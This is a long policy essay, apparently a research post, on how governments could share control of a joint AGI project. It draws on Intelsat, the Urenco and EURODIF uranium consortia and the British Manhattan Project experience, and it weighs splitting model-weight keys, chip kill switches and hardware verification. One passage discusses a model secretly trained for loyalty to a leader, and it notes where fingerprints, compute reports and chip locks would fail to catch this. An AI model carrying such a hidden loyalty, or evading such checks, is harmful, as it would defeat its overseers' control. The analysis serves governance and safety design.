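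Counterweights among the members are also valuable because a joint project would face weaker outside checks than a project led by one state. If one state leads, other countries could threaten it with war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until it gives them the model weights. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, this is less likely to happen to a consortium, which would be more powerful and might include the whole chip supply chain.

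### Whether members lose their reason to compete

In Forethought's draft treaty, members promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approves. They also accept oversight to verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research. In return they get a share of the profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy the best chips. A member that keeps its promise has no immediate use for most of the knowledge its engineers bring home from the project. It also saves a lot of money by not duplicating the project.

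The treaty limits computing, though, and leaked methods would let a member do more with the same amount of it. At the rate of improvement that Aschenbrenner estimated, a program whose methods are two years ahead can do with 10^27 operations what would otherwise take 10^28. A member could therefore stay under the limit and still train a model far stronger than the other governments expected. MacAskill would let the project change the limit as methods improve, but setting it correctly would require knowing which methods had leaked.

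Intelsat offers some evidence on how members behave when they have a right to the technology. European governments first considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system, but realized they lacked the means and negotiated instead. According to Hadshar, access to the underlying technology was one of the main benefits they obtained. The interim agreements of 1964 gave members satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to all inventions, technical data and information, so a French or Japanese member that took Intelsat's technical data home was using something it had paid for.

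The project worked despite this openness. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, reached global coverage in 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Its members remained interested in having their own systems, however. The interim agreements had ruled out regional systems, but the definitive agreements that replaced them in 1973 included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Eutelsat in Europe, in the 1980s.

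Membership seems to have delayed competition without removing the motive for it, and some of the delay may have occurred because the Europeans were so far behind. How much the shared data helped the later competitors is also unclear. European governments had their own joint space research organization, and Hadshar does not trace any rival system to Intelsat's files. For AI, a delay of a decade might be enough, since MacAskill's treaty is only an interim arrangement, which governments would replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

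The United States also had less to lose by sharing satellite technology than it would by sharing AGI. It wanted a quick propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a network that served developing countries was a good way to get one. Armed forces built separate, classified satellite systems, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from those programs, so even this generous arrangement left out much of the most sensitive knowledge. Comsat, a private American company, managed the network for its first 15 years. Intelsat is therefore evidence about sharing data with partners, but offers little about working alongside them.

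Hadshar expects an AGI project to need tighter limits because its military uses would matter more. One option is to give a few founding members full access to the technology and later members less. Restricting membership to the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence, would avoid some trust problems but exclude the Netherlands and Japan, which have the most leverage over the United States because of their place in the chip supply chain.

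A member that fears a breakout has a reason to keep a national program in reserve, whatever treaty it has signed. The fear will be greater if the host has 52 percent of the votes and controls who enters the building. Foreign staff with real access could reduce it, because their governments would not have to take the host's word for what was going on. Mixed staffing therefore gives each member less reason to compete with the project, although what its engineers learn also makes it better able to. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the members trust one another to begin with, but planners who consider only leaks will overlook the reduced incentive to compete.

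### A partnership that intends to share

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, avoids much of the conflict by leaving out the United States and China. It proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies that cannot build frontier AI alone. For these countries, mixed staffing is mainly a way to find enough good people. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The members would "call home" many of them with substantial salaries and an inspiring project. The count is generous, since it includes a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California, and the most-cited researchers are not necessarily the people who train frontier models.

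The staff would work at a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, to bring together a critical mass of talent. The Blueprint says Meta has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked that critical mass, despite having plenty of data and computing power. Engineers from many countries would work in the same rooms and learn a great deal from one another.

The members would want that knowledge to spread. They could regularly share research findings, and their agreement would provide for sharing jointly developed industrial secrets, because leading laboratories protect their methods mainly through secrecy and seldom through patents. The plan also treats wider spread of the technology as an advantage of joint development. Members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold everything than a single state would to withhold what it has.

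The Blueprint covers security in much less detail. Countries could take part at different levels that take account of national security risks, but the Blueprint has no rules for vetting staff, monitoring them or limiting what they may take to a country outside the partnership. These gaps would matter little while the partnership was behind the frontier and had few secrets worth stealing. If it caught up, a foreign intelligence service could target the member with the weakest staff security and obtain secrets that all the members had paid for.

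The partnership would also benefit from the leaks that American laboratories fear. A French researcher who leaves OpenAI for one of the core facilities would bring years of experience with OpenAI's methods.

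## The case for sharing control but not technical knowledge

A government can own part of a project, vote on its decisions and use what it produces without sending anyone to learn how the technology works. Supporters of this middle position want several governments in charge without the leaks that come from having engineers from several governments inside the project. A similar arrangement has existed in Europe since the 1970s in companies that enrich uranium.

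### Involvement and access in shared nuclear plants

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, for example by spinning uranium gas at high speed in cylinders called centrifuges. Most power plants need about 3.5 percent and weapons usually need about 93 percent, but the same machines can produce both.

In 2004 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not use civilian nuclear programs to make weapons, asked a group of experts whether countries could share nuclear fuel plants instead of each building its own. The resulting IAEA report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), is the fullest account of how to share control while withholding technology, though it also covers sharing both. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel has already done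 six-tenths of the work of making weapons material, because the early stages of enrichment take most of the effort. Without outside restraint, its operators might need only a few months to produce enough for a bomb.

The experts weighed the risk of diversion against the risk of diffusion. Diversion means secretly taking material from the plant. They reasoned that deeper involvement by a multinational team makes diversion less likely, "provided that there is no collusion", because the team's members have different nationalities and interests. Diffusion, their word for leaks of sensitive technology, becomes more likely as participants gain more access to that technology.

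The report uses separate scales for involvement and access. Involvement ranges from only buying the product, through part ownership, management and operation of the plant, to joint research, design and construction. Access has four levels, and the table pairs each with a rough AI analogy that does not come from the experts.

| Access level for a nuclear plant | Rough equivalent in an AI project |
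|---|---|
| Full access | Seeing the training methods, code and model weights |
| Assembly and maintenance know-how | Installing and repairing the training systems, without the research behind them |
| Operational know-how | Running finished models, without learning how the project trained them |
| None | Using the models over the internet |

The middle position combines fairly high involvement, up to a share in management, with access near the bottom of the table. The two middle levels would be harder to separate from full access in AI than in enrichment, because an engineer who repairs a training system usually has to read its code, whereas a technician can run a sealed centrifuge from a manual.

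The first advantage the experts listed for building a new joint plant was that multinational oversight, management and staff would leave less opportunity for diversion, theft and breakout. The first disadvantage was that the same arrangement would broaden access to know-how and so raise the risk of spreading it, unless the plant followed the model of EURODIF, one of Europe's two enrichment consortia.

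### Urenco and EURODIF

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands founded the other consortium, Urenco, in 1971. Their main motive was commercial, since none could enrich uranium at a competitive cost if it supplied only its own reactors. All three had equal access to centrifuge improvements. Building a plant in Germany was politically sensitive at the time, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands, where an international team ran it.

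Managers run Urenco's business, while a Joint Committee of the three governments decides who may buy its services, where major plants go and who may receive technical information. According to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), the committee must decide by consensus, so any one government can block a transfer.

EURODIF, which dates from 1973, had five investors: France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. Iran had taken over a share from Sweden (Nephew and Clawson, 2025, *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*). A single plant in France was to enrich uranium for all five, and each was entitled to a share of the output equal to its share of the investment. The plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, and only France had the barrier technology.

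Foreign investors together owned most of EURODIF at one stage, yet France managed and operated the plant and kept the technology to itself. According to a document quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France then held 43 percent, with 28 percent held directly and 15 percent through its 60 percent stake in a company that owned a quarter of EURODIF. Iran held 10 percent through the same company, and Italy, Spain and Belgium held the remaining 47 percent.

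The experts thought EURODIF was the better model for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but expected it to appeal only to countries content to receive fuel and leave the rest to the host. They judged Urenco's model appropriate for partners that had already developed their own know-how, and EURODIF's better when most had not. By that test, an AI project between the United States and eight countries well behind it should follow EURODIF's model. A project such as EFAI, whose seven members start from roughly similar positions, could follow Urenco's.

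Urenco itself has moved toward withholding its technology. After A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge know-how in the 1970s and used it for Pakistan's weapons program, the three governments strengthened their protection of it. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, now owns the designs. Hibbs and Rengifo call the plants that use its centrifuges "black boxes", because even the companies operating them cannot see the technology inside. In a few "gray" areas, the firm shares limited classified information with safety regulators and the people who build the centrifuges. France, which had once kept its partners out, joined this arrangement when the French company Areva bought half of the technology firm, though Areva's own plant operators may not see the designs.

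### What EURODIF's partners could not judge or obtain

By 2005 EURODIF's plant was becoming uneconomic. Electricity alone cost nearly $60 per unit of enrichment, which sold for $90 to $110, and centrifuges needed far less electricity. The other shareholders could take part in the broad decision to change technology, but they could not see a detailed assessment of the technical risks and had to rely entirely on France's own confidential one. The IAEA experts warned that partners with a lot of money at stake might find this unacceptable, and thought Urenco had a distinct advantage in this respect.

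A Dutch delegate voting on whether to deploy an AI model could be in the same position. MacAskill's plan gives partners a say in that decision. But if only American staff know how the model was trained and how it behaved in testing, the delegate has to rely on their summary, which makes the vote a weaker check than it appears.

Iran had trouble obtaining the enriched uranium itself. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 in return for the right to buy 10 percent of the plant's output, and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government canceled the agreement and stopped paying. It later asked for the uranium, but France said the contract had expired in 1990. France repaid $1.6 billion, including interest, under a settlement at the end of 1991.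 EURODIF never delivered any fuel to Iran, although Iran remained an indirect shareholder.

Iran canceled first, so the host did not simply cheat its partner. But Iranian officials still cite the episode as proof that they cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium at home. A partner state that depended on the host for access to AI models could draw the same conclusion and start a national program. Withholding the project's methods would slow that program but also give the partner another reason to start it.

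Partners therefore need secure access to the product as well as votes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which includes a plan for an American-led allied project, describes two ways to provide it. Users in member states could use the model over the internet. This is better for security, but whoever runs the servers could cut them off. Or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would make members more independent but create more places from which the weights could be stolen.

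Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest combining the two. The project would send the model to special chips in the partner's own data centers. The partner could use it privately and the project could not take it back, but nobody could extract the weights or remove the safeguards. If such chips worked, they would solve most of Iran's problem with EURODIF. But Aarne and Petrie warn that an attacker who compromised a single device might be able to extract a powerful model.

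### How Urenco made withdrawal costly

Through the late 1970s and the 1980s, Urenco was less of a joint enterprise than it appeared. The three countries had already invested heavily in their own centrifuges, and in 1974 they decided to let each shareholder keep developing its own. At first each partner was to own an equal part of every plant, but the host's share rose to two-thirds and later to 90 percent. Each country could design and manufacture centrifuges and build and operate a plant, so any of them could have left with everything it needed.

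In 1993 Urenco reorganized and divided the work. Plant design went mainly to Britain, centrifuge manufacture to the Netherlands, and centrifuge research and development to Germany. The treaty still lets a member withdraw on a year's notice, and it could take over the plant on its soil and keep it running. The main disadvantage of leaving would be that growth became harder, because the country would have difficulty making centrifuges for new capacity and would have to rebuild whatever part of the research and design it had given up.

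This division of expertise protects against breakout without putting foreign engineers in every control room, because each country relies on what the others' people know how to do. It also limits leaks, since a Dutch specialist in manufacturing has little occasion to learn the latest German research. But nobody knows how well the protection would hold if a member left, because Germany, Britain and the Netherlands have all stayed in. All three had also once mastered the whole process, and such knowledge takes time to fade.

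An AI project could divide its work in a similar way, with one country preparing the training data, for example, another running the main training and a third making later adjustments. This might seriously hamper the work, because a problem at one stage often has its cause at another and researchers need to discuss both. Chips already offer a more natural division. Aarne and Petrie note that no single country has the whole supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. If the United States broke out of a joint project, it could keep using the chips it had, much as a departing Urenco member could keep using its plant, but it would struggle to get more. This would deter a host that expected a long contest. It would deter much less if the existing chips were enough to run AGI, because the host might find a way around the shortage before it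 did much harm.

### Splitting the weights

MacAskill's proposal applies the same logic to the finished model. To prevent an American breakout, the project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, and at least six founders (two-thirds) would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible".

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a reliable method for sharing a secret in this way in 1979. Encryption scrambles a file with a key, which is a long number, so the project only needs to split the key. In the simplest case, where any two people can recover the key together, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one other point on the line. A line through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one person learns nothing about the key, but two points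 determine the line and therefore the key. To require six people, the project would use a curve with six unknown coefficients, which takes six points to determine, so five founders who pooled their points would still know nothing about the key.

This suits the middle position well, because the Dutch government would hold real power over the model without learning anything about AI from its point on the curve. The United States may be less happy with a plain six-of-nine rule. Any four founders could keep the weights locked, but the United States could not do so alone, and six of its partners could unlock them without it. By contrast, its 52 percent of the votes lets it block any major decision. The project could fix this by always requiring the American part of the key, which would not weaken the protection against an American breakout.

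The more serious problem is that somebody has to unlock the weights and load them onto chips before anyone can use the model, and whoever controls those machines might then copy them. The weights also change during weeks or months of training, before there is a finished model to lock. An American team could save a copy the day before the founders received their parts of the key. Splitting the key protects a model in storage, but it protects a model in use only if the chips keep the weights hidden from their operators. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that chips' protected zones still need research before governments could rely on them for this kind of purpose.

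### Sharing the off switch

MacAskill would also give the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches for the project's data centers. A remote switch is of little use if the host can cut the connection, so it would be better for the chips to stop when they receive no signal. In a design by James Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks on each chip hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works. Unless a new license arrives with a valid cryptographic signature, the allowance reaches zero and the chip fails. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100. If several governments had to sign each license, a host that expelled its partners would lose the licenses its chips need to keep running.

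Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use such vetoes often. The vetoes would be useful in bargaining, because a country that is behind could use them to press the leader to slow down or share more. In a joint project, the Dutch government could ask for an explanation of a suspicious training run and refuse to renew the license until it got one.

The tools are not ready, however. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and puts joint cryptographic approval of training runs in the lowest group, "speculative". It has no prototype, and there is no settled answer to what happens when one government fails to respond. Off switches inside chips still need research. For a related mechanism, which meters a chip's computing, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for wide deployment. A joint project could move faster,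 since only its own chips would need the switch. But the United States would have to accept others being able to turn off its computers, which many countries would object to on grounds of sovereignty.

Thomson and Forden (2006), in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, proposed a nuclear version of the idea, an enrichment plant in Iran that Iran and Western governments would own and operate together, with Western technicians present around the clock. To deter Iran from seizing the plant, they suggested centrifuges that would destroy themselves. In one version, quoted by Lewis (2006) in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, a bearing that is very hard to make would break if anyone stopped the centrifuge to convert the plant to weapons uranium. The centrifuges would be 50 times as powerful as Iran's own and correspondingly hard to repair. In an open letter, Thomson also argued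 that foreign staff would make the plant harder to expropriate and that sealing the technology would make it harder to copy.

Lewis had already dismissed self-destruction as "too clever by half" in 2006 on the blog Arms Control Wonk, and asked for an example of any large industrial plant with such a mechanism. Nephew and Clawson advise negotiators to assume that Iran could seize any facility on its soil, whoever runs it at first, and note that foreign inspectors could become hostages. The precedent is also less useful for AI because Thomson and Forden's plan relied on the host not understanding the machines, while the host of an American-led AI project would understand them best.

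Partners would therefore have to make sure that the host had not tampered with the locks. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards. They suggest that countries design the security parts together, or that each bloc supply its own security processor, with the chip locking if the processors disagree. Each major bloc could also keep a representative in the factory. This would be a narrower form of mixed staffing, in which engineers from partner countries would learn a great deal about secure chips but almost nothing about training AI.

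Testing would help only against large-scale tampering. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, taking apart one of every thousand chips produced, chosen at random, would catch at least one altered chip about 63 percent of the time. A thief who needs only one altered chip to extract a model would have a 99.9 percent chance of getting it past the same test.

### Whether outsiders would recognize misuse

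The main objection to the middle position is that people who are kept away from a technology may not recognize its misuse. Suppose the Dutch government holds part of the key and a kill switch, and the American managers report that they are retraining a model to be more polite. If they are instead making it secretly loyal to the American president, the same chips will run for about as long and use about as much electricity, so the Dutch will have no reason to use their power to stop the work. A Dutch engineer on the training team might have seen the training examples and questioned whether they were meant to teach politeness.

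Nuclear inspectors have long worked under a similar constraint. Plant owners do not want outsiders to examine their centrifuges, and inspectorates prefer that their own staff not learn how to build them. So the inspectors use indirect evidence. Outside the centrifuge halls, they compare the uranium entering and leaving the plant with what the owner has declared. They can also enter the halls at short notice to look around, measure radiation, check seals and take samples. Particles in the samples can show that a plant licensed to enrich uranium to 5 percent has gone higher, even if the inspector does not know how the centrifuges work.

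Supporters of the middle position can answer that AI needs its own version of these inspections. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building a mechanism into AI chips that would act as a trusted third party, because checking AI development through ordinary openness could speed the transfer of technology between rivals. The chips could report how much computing a training run used and produce a digital fingerprint of the training data, which would change if anyone altered the data after the members approved it. Some evidence is available without new chips, and physical inspections of data centers are already possible. According to Ansari, software that monitors power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

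With measures like these, partners who knew very little about training methods could still detect a large hidden training run or a run that departed from the approved plan. Such runs make up much of what a host might do to prepare a breakout, so the objection is weaker than it seems.

Verifying that the project follows its approved plan does not protect members if the plan itself is bad. In uranium enrichment, a single number separates fuel from weapons material, but AI has no comparable measure. Aarne and Petrie observe that malicious use often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, which a chip cannot detect. A fingerprint can prove that the training data are the same data the members approved, but not that the data are harmless. It will still match if a secret loyalty was hidden in the data from the start.

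Somebody from a partner country therefore has to read the data and the code. Urenco's "gray" areas are one model for limiting what could leak. Safety regulators there see some classified designs because they could not judge the plant otherwise, but the host country's other officials do not. An AI project could likewise give full access to perhaps ten inspectors from partner countries, vet them thoroughly and restrict where they work afterward, while keeping other foreign staff out of the research. Ten people who have read everything could still leak more than a hundred who have each seen a small part. But the inspectors would gain less tacit knowledge than working engineers, so they would be less useful to a national program and probably also a little worse at noticing problems.

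All these checks depend on partners having time to act. The IAEA experts hoped that other countries would learn of a breakout at a shared nuclear plant within the three months they might have to respond. Partners may have a similar interval if the host seizes an unfinished AI model, but the host could use a finished one the same day. Once the model is finished, partners have to rely on locks that work without anyone raising the alarm, such as chips that stop working when their license expires. Those would work if the host openly expelled its partners, but if it hid the misuse, the partners would probably keep renewing the license.

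## What British scientists took home from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was mostly American, but Britain and Canada were partners from 1943, and British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs. A year after the war, the United States took sole control of the results and stopped sharing information. The British scientists went home with what they remembered, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. This is one of the clearest examples of what happens when a host shuts out a partner whose staff already know much of the technology.

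### From leader to junior partner

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235. *Crucial?*, a paper on Britain's part in the wartime work, explains that scientists had previously thought it would take tons. A scientific committee code-named MAUD developed the idea, and by September 1941 Britain had become the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb.

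Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British showed little interest. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, explains that they thought they were ahead in the science and overlooked how little industrial capacity they could spare. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's trusted scientific adviser, also saw a danger in letting the Americans do the work, warning that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could "dictate terms to the rest of the world". He did not want to be at the mercy of a neighbor, however much he trusted it.

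Within a year, Britain had lost its bargaining position. The MAUD Committee had forecast a bomb by the end of 1943, but in 1942 Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot enrichment plant. The American program had meanwhile moved from research to production under General Leslie Groves, who restricted what the British could learn.

James Conant, one of the scientists directing American war research, wanted to end most of the remaining exchange of information with Britain. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a letter of December 1942 in which he argued that the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the war. Britain was not producing bomb material, so it could not use information about production in time. Leaving the British out would also make secrecy easier. But Conant saw that sharing research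 while withholding engineering would be hard, because "the line between research and development is nebulous" and the same people often did both.

Churchill eventually persuaded Roosevelt to let the British back in. By then they were asking to join a project that could do without them.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill secretly signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on August 19. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to give information to third parties unless both agreed. Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree on the program of work and allocate scarce materials.

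The agreement set three access levels. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers could exchange information about the whole project. Scientists could exchange information fully with those in the other country working on the same part of the research. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve "ad hoc arrangements" wherever these would help finish the project quickly.

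Groves used that last provision to keep most of the engineering from the British. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that its wording was "just the kind of language Groves needed". A vague rule on access thus favored the host, whose managers decided from day to day who could enter which building.

The promise about consent worked better, at least during the war. Britain formally agreed in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, and *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) concludes that both countries respected this part of the agreement until the war ended. Nobody knows whether the promise would have stopped the Americans from using the bomb if Britain had refused.

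### What the British could see

After the agreement, James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, gave up the idea of a wartime project in Britain and sent people to America instead. The table shows where they went. It is based on Fakley's *The British Mission* and, for Hanford, on Wellerstein.

| Site or team | Work | British access |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | 19 scientists in many groups, but none in those handling plutonium chemistry and metallurgy |
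| Berkeley, California | Separating uranium with magnets | About 35 scientists, fully integrated with the Americans |
| Gaseous diffusion team | Separating uranium by pumping gas through barriers | A short stay, with everyone gone by the fall of 1944 |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium in reactors | Almost none, apart from one visit by Chadwick |

The British Mission at Los Alamos was small but well placed. Six of its members led joint groups, including Frisch, whose group first measured how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that made the plutonium bomb possible, and Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting consultant, helped the Americans understand how its parts would move under pressure. William Penney joined the inner group that made the laboratory's main technical decisions. He also sat on the committee that listed Japanese target cities and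 watched the bombing of Nagasaki from an observation plane.

These posts gave Britain a good view of what the Americans were building and how they meant to use it, but almost no power to interrupt the work. Los Alamos had around 3,000 technical staff by 1945 (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*), so the 19 British scientists made up well under 1 percent. Groves often praised their contribution but added that the United States could have managed without them. He disliked working with the British, so this may be ungenerous, but the bombs would probably have been finished only somewhat later if the Mission had withdrawn.

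Members of the Mission saw much of the bomb's design, even though it was the most secret part of the work, but not the factories that made the plutonium. Britain could therefore learn how to build a bomb without learning how to make the plutonium for it. The largest British team, at Berkeley, learned a way of enriching uranium that Britain did not need for its first bomb, which used plutonium.

### How the United States took sole control

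In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" on atomic energy should continue after Japan's defeat until both decided to end it, according to a record published by the U.S. State Department. But Roosevelt never told anyone else in the American government about this second agreement, and he died the following April. In November 1945 Truman signed a joint declaration with Britain and Canada that promised continued scientific exchange, but that did not last either.

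The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act, ended the exchange that August. An early version had allowed some international exchange, but the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened opponents of sharing. The final Act barred exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered information about making atomic weapons and producing material for them. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to help a foreign country faced up to 20 years in prison, and the penalty could be death if the intent was to injure the United States.

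A treaty that the Senate had approved, or a later agreement that Congress approved, would have overridden the Act. The Quebec Agreement was only a secret arrangement between two leaders, and Truman's administration still had to disclose it to the congressional committee on atomic energy in 1947. A partner in an AI project would be similarly exposed if its rights depended on a promise that the host's legislature had never seen.

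The law applied even to work the British had done themselves, so members of the mission could no longer read their own reports (Piccolo 2023, *Los Alamos and the British Mission*). The last member, Ernest Titterton, left Los Alamos in April 1947.

British staff could do little about any of this. Congress debated the bill in public and the British government could follow it from London, so the staff had no hidden plan to uncover. Refusing to work would not have helped, since the United States already had working bombs and thousands of Americans who knew how to make more. The equivalent in a joint AI project would be a breakout after the model was finished.

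Britain had more leverage from uranium, because it was receiving half the ore shipped from the Congo while the American program was critically short. After months of negotiation, the two governments reached an arrangement in January 1948. The United States got more uranium and freed itself from the Quebec Agreement, including the need for British consent to use the bomb. In return, Britain received some technical information, a small part of what its scientists' presence had failed to secure. Officials in Washington soon began to dispute how much they should share.

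### What Penney's team remembered

On January 8, 1947, a secret committee of six British ministers decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told them that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Penney heard of the decision only in May, when the government asked him to lead the work, and he began assembling a team in June.

Penney finished a report, *Plutonium Weapon – General Description*, on July 1. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Britain's First Plans for Developing an Atomic Bomb*, the report described the main features of Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. It also divided the work of copying Fat Man into tasks and listed questions that needed more research. Tuck wrote a far more detailed set of technical notes around the same time. Colleagues called the notes "Tuck's Bible", and the British government has never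 released them.

The Mission had left its written records in America, as the rules required, so the team had to work largely from memory. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) explains that Groves's restrictions had prevented any one British scientist from seeing the whole project. Penney's report therefore combined what all of them knew, and Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy in the Mission, remembered more than most.

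Dividing up knowledge, one of the usual defenses against leaks, works fairly well against a lone spy, who can pass on only one part. The British case shows that it works much less well against a partner government, which can bring its returning staff together to fill in one another's gaps. The managers of an AI project might place one Dutch engineer in each of ten teams and think that no Dutch citizen knew too much, but the Dutch government could learn a good deal from all ten.

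The former Mission members could list the bomb's components and explain clearly how it worked. They also knew to avoid a simpler design, in which a gun would fire one piece of plutonium into another, so the British team could go straight to implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Los Alamos had planned to build the gun design, but in 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors was likely to set off a weak explosion before the pieces had come together properly. They abandoned the design that July, more than a year after the laboratory opened, and had to reorganize much of their work around implosion.

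### What Britain had to work out again

The hope was that a manual written from memory would let Britain copy the American bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". MacKenzie concludes that this hope was largely disappointed.

Producing plutonium was the largest task. British engineers under Christopher Hinton had to design reactors and chemical plants without having worked at Hanford. The first production reactor, at Windscale in northwest England, started up in 1950, and the site was producing usable plutonium by 1952. Britain also got some plutonium from Chalk River, the Canadian site that had grown out of the wartime partnership.

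Turning plutonium into bomb parts was also difficult. The British knew a few handling tricks from Los Alamos, but their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy". None of them knew how to make a container that would not dissolve in molten plutonium or react with it. These gaps were in areas handled by groups that had not admitted British members, which suggests that Groves's restrictions slowed the British program.

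Even where former Mission members knew the subject well, British scientists had to repeat many experiments because the detailed results had stayed in America. The team understood the explosive lenses and felt confident about them, but could not stop the castings from shrinking unevenly and eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Production workers knew what the finished electrical circuits looked like, but had to invent and practice ways of assembling them.

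The British bomb also differed from the American one. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon, as the Americans had done, and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in the air. This raised new safety problems, and Penney changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951. Each change forced the team to redo calculations it had hoped to recall from memory.

The number of people needed is perhaps the clearest sign of how much remained to be done. In November 1944 British planners imagined a postwar research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, covering both reactors and weapons. By early 1952 the program employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon itself. Some of the delay arose because other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and had little to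 do with missing knowledge. The team was still rushing in the final year and solved serious problems at the last moment. It tested the bomb on October 3, 1952, inside a ship off the coast of Australia, after the United States had refused to let Britain use its test site in Nevada.

### How long later programs took

MacKenzie's account of the British program comes from a 1995 study with Graham Spinardi of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design. They asked whether a country with the right materials and good written instructions could easily build a bomb. If so, later programs should have been much faster than the first, but if the work also depended on tacit knowledge, each would have had to develop it again.

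The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected bomb design to be fairly easy. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The laboratory instead grew to thousands of people, mainly because the practical engineering was so difficult. American designers interviewed decades later still described their work as partly an art. They estimated that a new designer needed five years to become useful, and one had tried to write a classified textbook but given up.

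The table gives the study's approximate dates for the five best-documented programs.

| Country | Start of development | First test | Years | Had staff from an earlier successful design team? | Began by copying an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
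| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No |

As far as the authors could tell, every later program took longer than the original, although its staff knew from the start that a bomb would work. This supports their view that information alone saves less time than people expect. But the table does not straightforwardly support the idea that returning staff make a program fast. Britain's was the only later program with people from an earlier design team, and it took longer than the Soviet program and about as long as the French one.

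The countries differed in too many other ways for the table to settle the question. Stalin gave the Soviet bomb enormous priority, while postwar Britain was short of money and skilled workers. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge the more basic problem that each country had to produce bomb material as well as design a weapon. If the material took five years, even perfect knowledge of the design could not have brought the test forward. They therefore draw no conclusion about how many years design takes. They also caution that some of the designers they interviewed opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and so had a reason to stress the need for hands-on experience.

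A comparison within the United States avoids the problem of materials, because the country already had plenty of bomb material when the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Livermore staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, but the two laboratories were rivals and did not always work together easily. Livermore's first two bombs failed badly, and its third test, of a hydrogen bomb, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's designers had chosen to try something new, so the failures are weak evidence about copying. They do suggest that access to the documents did not give the new laboratory Los Alamos's judgment about what would work.

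### The French scientists in Montreal

France offers a useful comparison because its scientists had worked on reactors. After the German invasion in 1940, several of them escaped to Britain with their country's stock of heavy water, which some reactors need. In 1942 Britain moved the reactor team to Canada, where it joined the new Montreal Laboratory. The laboratory later became part of the Manhattan Project, but Groves gave it little American information.

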